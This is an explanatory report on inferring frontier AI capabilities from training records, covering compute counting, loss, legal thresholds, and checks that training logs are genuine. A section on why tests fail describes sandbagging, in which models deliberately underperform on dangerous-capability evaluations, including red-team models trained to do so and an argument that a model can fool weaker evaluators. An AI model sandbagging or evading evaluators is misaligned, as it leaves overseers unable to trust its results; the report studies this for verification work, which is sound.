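# Inferring the capabilities of frontier AI models from their training records

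## What training records contain and why a verifier would use them

A company that trains a large AI model (the developer) keeps detailed records of the process, including which chips it used and for how long, the size of the model, the text the model learned from, and how quickly its errors fell. Some of these quantities track what the finished model can do. An outsider who has to judge the model (the verifier) can therefore try to infer its abilities from these records instead of relying only on tests. The verifier might be a regulator, a treaty inspector, or an auditor invited by the developer.

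### How developers make a model, and what loss measures

A language model learns in two broad stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Post-training covers everything afterwards, mainly fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards outputs that succeed at a task.

The chief scientists of two leading developers describe the second stage, post-training, differently. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes for Anthropic that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by Jakub Pachocki, says that pretraining creates a model's abilities and later techniques draw them out. Both men were discussing Pachocki's November 2026 proposal that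 developers pace AI by agreed limits on pretraining loss. If post-training only draws out existing abilities, a verifier could use pretraining records to largely determine what a model could ever do, but those records would be much less informative if post-training teaches new skills.

Pretraining loss is the average error in predicting the next token. The loss on a single token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that probability is 0.5, the loss is 0.69 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. At a probability of 0.9 the loss is 0.11, and at 0.01 it is 4.61. The average over these three tokens is 1.80, and most of it comes from the third. Developers compute the average over a large body of held-out text, which is text not used in training. Some report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 is a perplexity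 of 2, which is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens. Log-perplexity is another name for the loss.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post. A task score is a model's result on a benchmark or a practical task, such as the share of exam questions it answers correctly. Verifiers care about task scores, but training records mostly contain compute and loss, and the difficulty lies in inferring the scores from them.

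### What a developer has on file

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a scheme for policing large training runs. The scheme requires each developer to store a transcript of every run, including the training data, the hyperparameters (the settings of the run) and checkpoints (copies of the model's weights saved during training).

| Record | What it holds | What a verifier could learn |
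|---|---|---|
| Compute logs | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Training compute |
| Model size and token count | Parameters in the model, tokens it processed | A second, independent estimate of compute |
| Run settings | Learning rates, share of steps spent on reinforcement learning | How the developer divided its effort between the stages |
| Loss curves | Loss on held-out text as training went on | How well the pretrained model predicts text |
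| Data lists | Sources, amounts, filters | Whether the model saw, say, code for cyberattacks, or the answers to a test |
| Checkpoints | Weights at intervals during the run | Whether the declared run really produced this model |
| Post-training logs | Fine-tuning sets, training tasks, rewards | Which skills the developer trained for, including gains that leave the pretraining loss untouched |

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the amount and allocation of compute and the provenance of training data among the things that outsiders could verify now or soon. It describes much poorer prospects for verifying a model's inner workings, which even developers struggle to do.

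Developers also guard these files, and Kaplan remarks that labs rarely share loss data. METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It saw internal test scores, data on how the company trains its models and interviews with staff, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds its own successor). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. A verifier may therefore see records that the public never will, and may have to ask the public to trust its reading of them.

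The same audit shows why a verifier should not rely on any single record. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, so a verifier who had only counted chips would have missed the change.

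### Why tests alone may fail a verifier

The obvious alternative is to test the model. Passing a test shows that a model can do at least what was tested. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that failing shows very little, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the testers got the best out of the model. In their cybersecurity example, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory bug, on a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. When another project, Naptime, gave the same model a better scaffold, the software that organises a model's work and supplies its tools, the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several.

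Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance. An outside verifier will usually be worse at it than the developer, who has had months of practice with the model. It is also labor-intensive. An agent can fail for reasons unrelated to ability, such as a CAPTCHA or a broken server, and *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that a person can clear such obstacles by hand in a few long trials, but that this is impractical across hundreds of tasks. Large benchmarks therefore tend to measure a model's average performance, while the verifier wants to know its best.

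A verifier with access to the weights, the numbers that make up the model, could learn more by fine-tuning the model on the task in question. Developers have good reason to refuse this access, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. Fine-tuning also requires examples, so, as Barnett and Thiergart note, nobody can train a model to display its skill at finding a type of security flaw that humans have not yet discovered.

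Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, can originate with either the model or its developer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) mentions that bad actors might train a model to defeat tests for dangerous abilities. Its red team built stand-ins for such models by training them to do badly under set conditions. Prompting alone can have a similar effect. In one experiment in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), researchers measured models' normal scores on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, then told the models to hit a lower target and compared the results. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more susceptible.

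*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review, observes that in the well-known sandbagging studies the researchers told the model to underperform or gave it a reason to. That is a fair objection to the claim that models hide their abilities of their own accord. But a verifier who distrusts the developer still has reason to worry, because the developer can tell the model to underperform.

A theoretical argument in Mahran's *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) suggests that more testing of the same kind would not solve the problem. The paper models an evaluator by the distinctions it can draw between inputs. If the model can tell two inputs apart and the evaluator cannot, the model can answer both as though they were the same without the evaluator noticing. If the evaluator can tell them apart and the model cannot, the model has to treat them alike, and a thorough evaluator will catch it.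 A weaker evaluator can therefore establish a lower bound on the model's ability to distinguish inputs but never an upper bound, and only a sharper evaluator can raise the lower bound. The proof assumes that the model knows how the evaluator perceives inputs and can compute the reply a weaker model would give, which real models may manage only roughly.

If the result holds even approximately, the verifier has a problem, because the sharper evaluator would most likely be another AI model about as capable as the one under inspection. A government that wants to limit such models has good reason not to build one to inspect them, and a small agency could not afford to.

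### What the records might offer instead

Training records are useful when a model might deliberately do badly on tests, because most of them do not depend on how it behaves there. Answering badly does not change the number of chip-hours used to train it. The hope is that a verifier less capable than the model could use arithmetic and statistics to count the compute, read the loss, and compare both with the records of other models whose abilities are already known. In 2023, Shavit called training compute a proven indicator of capability, but said in the same passage that scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate compute to performance, could not yet reliably predict what models would be able to do. The main question in what follows is how far later work has closed that gap.

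Training records have at least two limits. First, part of Mahran's argument applies to records as it does to any instrument: one that gives the same reading for two models cannot be used to tell them apart. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a pretraining loss of about 0.904, but in the figures that IT之家 takes from Kaplan's post, they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Second, the developer wrote the records, so they need checking. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into confirming that the declared uses of chips were as the developer claims and confirming that there were no undeclared uses. It adds that even a perfectly verified fact, such as a training run below some number of operations, needs a separate analysis to show that it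 addresses the concern behind the rule.

### Forecast, upper bound and ranking

A verifier can use the same records to make a point forecast, set an upper bound, or rank models, and a method that does one of these well may do another badly. A point forecast is a single best estimate of a task score. An upper bound, or capability boundary, is a score that a stated share (such as 98%) of models with the same training compute fall below. A ranking only puts models in order, so the verifier knows which to examine first.

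Suppose that 100 earlier models used about as much compute as the new one. Their average score on a hacking test was 50, and 98 of them scored below 68. A rule requires strict safeguards for any model that can score 60. The forecast for the new model is 50, which is below the threshold, but the upper bound is 68, which is above it, so the verifier cannot clear the model from its records alone and has to investigate further. A ranking of models by likely capability would not show whether any of them could reach 60, but a verifier with ten models to inspect and enough staff for two might use it to decide where to start.

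Forecasts, bounds and rankings also fail in different ways. A forecast can be too high or too low, while a bound fails only when a model exceeds it. A 98% bound will fail for about two models in a hundred even if everything else goes right. A ranking can mislead even when the measurements are precise. In the figures that IT之家 reports, GPT-4.5 has a lower pretraining loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but a much lower index score (137 against 149), so a verifier who ranked by loss alone would have inspected the weaker model first.

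Underestimating a model's capabilities is worse than overestimating them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* warns that if a verifier rates a model too low, the developer may release it with too few safeguards, and users and third parties will not know of the risk. Rating it too high leads to some needless testing and delay. If each point of underestimation does harm a and each point of overestimation does harm b, a standard result in statistics is that expected harm is lowest when the verifier's estimate is the score that a fraction a/(a + b) of models fall below. A 98% bound is therefore the right choice for a verifier who thinks an underestimate is 49 times as harmful as an overestimate of the same size.

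A verifier that prefers false alarms to misses still has to limit its caution. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) face the same problem when deciding which uses of compute a limit on AI progress should cover. They also prefer false alarms to misses, and they note that a rule covering everything an AI company does would meet their basic requirements. They look for a narrower rule because that one would also restrict safety research. Setting the upper bound on every model's capability at 100 out of 100 would likewise be too blunt. The bound would never be wrong, but every model would still need full testing. A bound is useful only if it is low enough to clear some models and high enough that those models really are below the capability threshold.

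The verifier counts the training compute, for which some laws already set thresholds, and checks that the records are genuine and that no runs are missing. It then uses the compute and the pretraining loss to forecast task scores. Using scores from many other developers' models, it turns this forecast into an upper limit, which it may raise or lower for particular skills based on the list of training data. It adds one margin for abilities that appear suddenly at some scale, and another for what post-training, tools and extra computation at the time of use can add. The verifier can then compare the resulting bound with any existing test results.

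## Counting the training compute

Compute is the easiest quantity to extract from the records, and a verifier can count it in two ways. The parameter-based approach uses the size of the model and the amount of text it processed, while the hardware-based approach uses the chips and how long they ran. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, uses these names. Because the two approaches draw on different records, a verifier can compare their results to find errors in either one.

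### Counting from the model

The parameter-based approach uses a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed, with repeated text counted each time. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Reading the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

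Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small sub-networks, and a router sends each token to a few of them. For these models, N should be the number of active parameters, those that process a given token.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published unusually complete figures for one such model in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The count is therefore

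6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Using all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give 6.0 × 10^25, about 18 times the correct figure. The mistake would also have legal consequences, since it would put V3 well above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 instead of below it.

The formula is an approximation that omits the compute used by attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. This compute grows with the length of the text. It is usually a small omission in ordinary pretraining, but it matters more when a developer trains on very long documents, as DeepSeek did when it extended V3's maximum input to 32,000 and then 128,000 tokens.

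### Counting from the chips

The hardware-based approach multiplies four numbers:

C = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the most operations per second that a chip can perform. Utilisation is the share of that peak the run achieved. It is always well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

DeepSeek reports that pretraining V3 took 2.664 million GPU hours, or about 54 days on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. That is 9.59 × 10^9 chip-seconds. Dividing the 3.3 × 10^24 operations from the first method by this number gives about 343 trillion operations per second for each chip. The H800 has a peak of roughly 990 trillion per second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise. The implied utilisation is 35% of the 16-bit peak or 17% of the 8-bit peak. DeepSeek mixed 8-bit with more precise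 arithmetic, so neither peak is exactly the right comparison.

This ambiguity can produce large errors. Suppose a verifier had only the chip-hours and assumed 40% utilisation. The estimate would be 3.8 × 10^24 using the 16-bit peak, about 16% too high, and 7.6 × 10^24 using the 8-bit peak, more than double the figure from the model's size. The verifier needs to know which number format the developer used and, ideally, the logged utilisation.

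Because the 35% utilisation was calculated from the first count, it can't independently confirm that count, but it does show whether the two sets of records could describe the same run. If V3 had used all 671 billion parameters for every token, each chip would have had to run at more than three times its 8-bit peak, which is impossible. Smaller discrepancies are harder to interpret. If a developer declared half the true number of tokens, the implied utilisation would also halve, and the developer could blame a badly run cluster. The next step in the procedure is to check whether the declared figures are true.

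Outsiders usually have to estimate training compute from the chips used, because developers keep the size of their models secret. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data, analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 peaks at about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If the chips averaged 30% to 40% of that peak, the run used between 1.8 × 10^25 and 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. That whole range is above the EU's threshold and below the 10^26 FLOP that several US rules use.

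### What a simple count misses

The V3 figures above cover only pretraining. DeepSeek spent another 119,000 GPU hours training on longer inputs and 5,000 on post-training. If the chips ran at the same speed throughout, the whole run took about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the simple count is nearly complete for this model. DeepSeek says its total excludes earlier research and trial runs.

The simple count used to be nearly complete for most models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, says in an article written with Google DeepMind that pretraining accounted for 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers have since come to rely on several methods that the simple count misses or measures badly.

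One is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models this way. The computation includes training the student, training the teacher, and running the teacher to produce the outputs that the student copies. Regulators typically count only the student's training, according to Epoch AI. Suppose a student with 20 billion active parameters learns from a teacher with 400 billion. Training the student on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Running a model takes two operations per parameter per token instead of six, so producing the teacher's outputs for the same tokens takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly seven times as much as training the student. If the developer trained the teacher on 20 trillion tokens, that took another 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The student's total is then 1.2 × 10^24, 9.2 × 10^24 or 5.7 × 10^25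 FLOP, depending on what the verifier includes, and only the last is above the EU's threshold.

Synthetic data, meaning text that one model writes to train another, raises a similar problem. Microsoft's phi-4 is an extreme case. Epoch AI estimates that generating its synthetic data with OpenAI's GPT-4o took compute equal to about 25% of its pretraining budget. Developers also use models to filter data, to add reasoning steps to maths problems and, for the Chinese model Kimi K2, to write whole training environments with tasks and marking schemes. Even under a rule that includes synthetic data, it may be unclear whether the compute for these other uses counts.

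Reinforcement learning needs its own formula because the model generates attempts at a task, known as rollouts, before the developer scores them and updates the model. Generating a token takes two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes the usual six. Suppose a model of V3's size generates a trillion tokens and the developer trains on a quarter of them. Generation takes 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP and the updates take 5.6 × 10^22, a total of 1.3 × 10^23. A verifier who applied 6 × N × D to the tokens used for training would count less than half of that total. With the hardware-based approach, a verifier who applied the pretraining utilisation to the hours spent generating text would overestimate the compute, because chips usually achieve much lower utilisation when generating text than when training.

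V3's 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training come to about 6 × 10^21 FLOP at its pretraining speed. For R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning used one-fifth as much compute as the base model's pretraining. That would be about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a hundred times V3's post-training compute. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- or fivefold a year.

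Developers also train reward models, which score the rollouts. A lab may generate millions of answers to build one, and Epoch AI says existing rules don't count any of this computation.

### Rules for what to include

Erben and colleagues propose a rule that is "inclusionary by default". The developer counts all computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters of a deployed model, and must justify any omission under specific exclusions with clear criteria. On a natural reading, the rule covers rollouts that the developer trains on and teacher outputs that a student copies. It leaves out failed experiments because they changed no parameter in the final model, even though the developer learned from them. It is less clear whether to count the compute used to train the teacher. That training affects the student only through the teacher's outputs, but most of what the student learns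 originated there. If a developer distils one teacher into five models, counting all of the teacher's training compute towards each model would count the same run five times.

Existing counts already differ on easier questions, such as whether to include the compute used to generate synthetic data. The EU's AI Act includes it, while President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did not. Epoch AI's published estimates also leave it out, adding only pretraining and post-training. If a developer used 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model's pretraining and post-training, and another quarter of that to generate synthetic data, the total under the EU's rule would be 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the Act's threshold. Epoch AI's figure would be 9 × 10^24.

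A verifier who wants to infer capability should count training compute by the same rule for the new model as for the older models it is compared with. If the new model's count includes kinds of compute that the older models' counts leave out, its compute will look too large by comparison, and the estimate of its capability will probably be too high. It also helps to list each kind of compute separately instead of adding them up. Epoch AI argues that an operation used for reasoning training currently tends to raise capability much more than one used for further pretraining, so two models with the same total can differ greatly in capability.

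Westover and Sheffield avoid part of the accounting problem by looking at all of a company's computation instead of a single run. Their definition of work that advances AI has to hold even if companies relabel their activities to escape it, and they treat anything that takes little compute as negligible. This approach is useful for limiting the pace of AI because it covers research experiments. It is less useful to a verifier assessing one model, who needs to know which of the company's computation went into that model.

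### Effective compute and better algorithms

Even a perfect count measures only how much work the chips did. Developers keep finding better network designs, data and training procedures that achieve the same result with fewer operations. Effective compute adjusts for this by measuring the compute that a fixed older method would have needed for the same result. If a developer uses 10^24 FLOP on a run that would have taken 3 × 10^24 with last year's methods, the run's effective compute is 3 × 10^24 FLOP relative to those methods.

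GPT-5 shows why the adjustment matters. According to Transformer, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less pretraining compute for it than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. A verifier who assumed that more compute always means a stronger model would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

Estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely, largely because they measure different things. The lowest of the common estimates, about 3x a year, comes from pretraining loss. Researchers compared language models published over about a decade and calculated how much less compute the later ones needed to predict text as well as the earlier ones. An estimate of about 6x a year comes from scores on many benchmarks, so it also reflects improvements in post-training.

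The highest estimates, from 16x to 60x a year, measure catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls once someone has shown that its level of performance is possible. These figures probably overstate the improvement in the underlying methods. Later models are more likely to have had reasoning training, developers may have tuned them to the benchmarks, and more of the test questions may have leaked into their training data. Developers can also learn from the outputs of the model they are trying to match. But catch-up is the relevant measure for a government that wants to know how soon a second developer could reproduce a dangerous capability, because that developer can use all of these advantages except the ones that only inflate scores.

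The table below applies each rate for two years to a limit of 10^26 FLOP. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a training run at the limit t years from now achieves what would take g^t times as much compute today.

| Improvement per year | Factor after two years | What a 10^26 run is then worth in today's terms | Compute then needed for what takes 10^26 today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 9 | 9 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
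| 6x | 36 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 16x | 256 | 2.6 × 10^28 | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| 60x | 3,600 | 3.6 × 10^29 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

The calculation assumes that the improvement continues at a constant rate and is the same at every scale, but neither assumption is certain. Even at the slowest rate, a fixed limit becomes about nine times as permissive within two years. The results for the slowest and fastest rates differ by a factor of 400, which is much larger than any error in counting DeepSeek's chips.

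Two informed opinions, though not measurements, give some evidence that the slow estimates are now out of date. The 2026 essay *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of AI progress to algorithms. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and nothing else contributes, a 60% share implies that algorithms improve nearly 10-fold a year. A METR employee, speaking personally and quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also considers gains in compute efficiency a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

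### Thresholds in law and in proposals

Governments have used training compute mainly to decide which models deserve attention. Under some proposals, they would also use it to decide which models anyone may build.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Source | Purpose | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | Biden executive order, 2023 | Additional scrutiny of the largest models | Defunct |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | Defines the frontier models whose developers have safety duties | In force |
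| 10^26 | New York's RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities and may pose systemic risk | In force, with duties since August 2025 |
| 10^25 | Anthropic | Would replace 10^26 as the threshold for large developers | Proposed since June 2026 |
| 10^24 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Would ban larger training runs | Proposed treaty |
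| 10^23 | MIRI | Would ban larger post-training runs | Proposed treaty |
| 10^22 | MIRI | Would require monitoring of runs between this level and the ban | Proposed treaty |

A developer whose model crosses the EU's threshold must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. DeepSeek-V3's training run, at about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, falls below the threshold. MIRI, a research institute that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, would have banned that run, and R1-Zero's reinforcement learning would have exceeded MIRI's separate limit on post-training.

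The purpose of a threshold determines how governments should adjust it. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) defends thresholds as a way of finding models that might be the first to show a new danger, such as helping an amateur build a bioweapon. Governments would test those models and, if they found nothing dangerous, raise the threshold. Erben and colleagues similarly recommend using thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and advise against tying thresholds to a fixed level of capability. A threshold of this kind should rise as the leading developers use more compute. MIRI's limits, by contrast, are meant to prevent developers from reaching a level of capability, so they would have to fall as algorithms improve.

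### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

Both uses became harder to defend on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic reported that it had used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released that year. Some of those models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and many used considerably less compute than that. A regulator in California that looked only for runs above 10^26 FLOP could miss some of the most capable models in the world.

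The statement is narrower than some reactions suggested. It covers most of the released models, so some may have used more, and it does not extend to the stronger models that Anthropic was then using only internally. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relays a clarification that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. The clarification, as relayed, does not mention synthetic data or teacher models. This omission matters because a Claude model that learned from a larger one could have a low total of its own and still depend on a run that used much more compute. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to the post, thinks that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded 10^26, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too.

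Nesov's reply also shows how far off a careful outsider can be. He had estimated that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter. That is 78 trillion tokens, and 6 × N × D gives 3.0 × 10^26. After the disclosure he revised his guess to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7.3 × 10^25. He used the same formula both times, so the fourfold difference came entirely from his guesses about the inputs, which a verifier could have taken from the training records.

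Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, concluded that compute tracks the frontier less well than people expect, because algorithms account for much of the recent improvement. In IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, he says regulators should also consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. He supports the lower threshold of 10^25, even though he expects it to affect Anthropic more than most developers. The company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, although it cannot see their data.

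Kaplan goes further, according to another Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26, even if it did not limit the speed of its own research. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI development, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. Limits on a company's total compute could therefore slow it down where limits on single runs would not.

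backslashN considers the disclosure very bad news for international agreements. One proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public, on the reasoning that inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than Plan A's designers assumed, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 and newer methods are three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 to match it.

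At the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 37,500 H800 chips for 90 days, which would be difficult to hide. If algorithms improve by 6x a year, however, achieving the same result two years from now would take only about 1,040 of those chips for 90 days, roughly half as many as DeepSeek used for V3.

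## Checking that the records are genuine and complete

Every count in the previous section depends on the developer's logs being true. The records are genuine if the declared run happened as described, and complete if the developer left out no other runs. Comparing the count from the model with the count from the chips will catch careless mistakes, but a developer who invents the figures can make the two counts agree.

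Genuine records can still be incomplete. Suppose a developer provides an accurate account of a model's pretraining but leaves out a later round of reinforcement learning. The pretraining records would pass every check, and the verifier would still underestimate the model's capabilities.

### Tying a transcript to the chips

In Shavit's scheme, developers would keep a transcript of each training run, and verification would start with the chips that do the training. Each chip holds part of the model's weights in its memory. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would pause the work, copy those weights to the developer's storage and compute a hash of them. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anything in the file changes, and nobody can recover the contents from it. The chip would store the hash or send it to a server that the verifier trusts,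 so the developer could not later substitute other weights.

The developer then has to supply the transcript of the run that produced each hash. The settings, the data and its order determine the weights almost exactly, so it should be very hard to find a false transcript that leads to the same weights.

The verifier retrains only selected segments of the transcript, because re-running all of it would take as much compute as the original training, and small hardware differences would make the two runs diverge anyway. For each segment, the verifier starts from one checkpoint, trains on the declared data, and measures how far the result is from the next checkpoint. If the distance is larger than hardware noise can explain, the declared data and settings did not produce that checkpoint. To protect the developer's secrets, this would all happen on a cluster that both sides trust and that has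 no outside connection.

Shavit took the re-running step from proof of learning, which other researchers devised to settle who owns a model. That method only has to stop forgers who use less compute than the original training run. A developer hiding a forbidden run might be willing to use more, and it also knows the true transcript. Shavit left a provably secure check for this harder case as an open problem. He adds that verifiers can keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does, because the developer has to commit to a transcript before knowing which tests it will face.

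### How many segments to re-run

Suppose that a share s of the segments is false and the verifier re-runs k of them, chosen at random. If re-running a false segment always exposes it, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − s)^k

The true chance is slightly higher, because the verifier never draws the same segment twice.

| Share of segments that are false | 10 re-run | 30 re-run | 100 re-run | 300 re-run |
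|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

Checking 29 randomly chosen segments gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment if a tenth of the run is false. If only a hundredth is false, the same chance requires 299 segments. Sampling can therefore catch wholesale fabrication with far fewer checks than it needs to catch a small change.

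The computation needed also depends on how often the developer saved checkpoints. If DeepSeek had divided V3's pretraining into 1,000 segments, re-running 29 of them would take about 77,000 GPU hours, or 2.9% of the run. With 10,000 segments, re-running 29 would take a tenth of that, but DeepSeek would have to store ten times as many checkpoints. The weights alone fill about 1.3 terabytes at 16-bit precision, so 10,000 copies would need about 13 petabytes.

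Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested the formula on networks of up to about 500,000 parameters, re-running ten segments of each run. With 10% of each run fabricated, 31% to 49% of runs passed, depending on the type of network, compared with the formula's prediction of at most 35%. With 30% fabricated, 2% to 4% passed, and with half fabricated, none did. The excess at 10% came almost entirely from chance in which segments were drawn, though in one run a partly fabricated segment fell within the tolerance for hardware noise.

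They also gave several statistical detectors the figures logged at each training step, including the loss and the size of the weight changes. The detectors rated a fabricated run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A plausible loss curve is therefore poor evidence that the training took place, which matters to anyone who hopes to infer a model's abilities from it.

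Sampling works only if the developer commits to the whole run before learning which segments the verifier will draw. In *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for people who pay someone else to train a model, the provider commits to the run, a random draw then selects intervals to audit, and the provider gets paid only if all of them pass. The verifier should also confirm that each segment starts where the previous one ended and that the last one ends with the model under inspection. Comparing hashes is enough for this, although Nguyen and colleagues have not yet added this check.

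### Proving what the model learned from

Because re-running is expensive, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for tests cheap enough to apply to every segment. One uses the fact that a model briefly does better on text it has just seen. For a passage d and a checkpoint W, they define

memorisation(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

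If the average held-out loss is 3.00 and the loss on the passage is 2.90, the score is 0.10. The score should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the passage, then fade. If it doesn't jump at the checkpoint expected from the transcript, the verifier has reason to suspect that checkpoint and re-run the segment.

The other test makes it hard to swap the dataset afterwards. The developer hashes the data and uses the result to generate both the model's starting weights and the order of the training examples. Changing a single bit of the data would change the order entirely, so it would no longer match the pattern of memorisation in the checkpoints.

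When the verifier samples 1% of the data in each segment, these tests use about 1.3% of the original training compute, or roughly 35,000 GPU hours for V3. Re-running segments takes additional compute. The tests could distinguish honest segments from those where the researchers had skipped as little as 5% of the data. Undeclared additions are harder to find, because a verifier cannot measure memorisation of text it does not know about. Re-running an affected segment exposes them, but small additions may go undetected, and a small amount of specialised text might matter a great deal for one dangerous skill.

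The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens. Training took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly 1/500,000 of the compute used to pretrain V3. Choi and colleagues also examined published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models. They found that the memorisation effect became clearer as the models grew, up to a billion parameters, but weakened near the end of training. The protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning, because nobody can fix the order of rollouts before the model has generated them.

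A verifier that has genuine checkpoints does not need the developer's loss curve, because it can run a checkpoint on held-out text and compute the loss itself. The only remaining question is whether that loss is comparable with those of other models.

### Proving a run without revealing it

All of these checks require someone, or at least a trusted cluster, to handle the developer's data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this, since it convinces the verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Baker and colleagues thought the method impractical for now because it would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself. Existing systems also first convert the model to exact arithmetic, whereas AI chips round their results. The largest model these systems have handled has 13 billion parameters, and one system needed about 250 seconds to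 prove a single step of fine-tuning.

In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed proving only randomly chosen parts of the computation, in the arithmetic that the chips actually use. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the model's design, its starting weights and its dataset.
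2. During training, the developer publishes hashes of intermediate results at every step. Devices attached to the network record hashes of the traffic between machines, as a witness that the developer does not control.
3. The verifier picks a step. The developer repeats it from stored weights and generates a proof that the results fit the published hashes and the recorded traffic.

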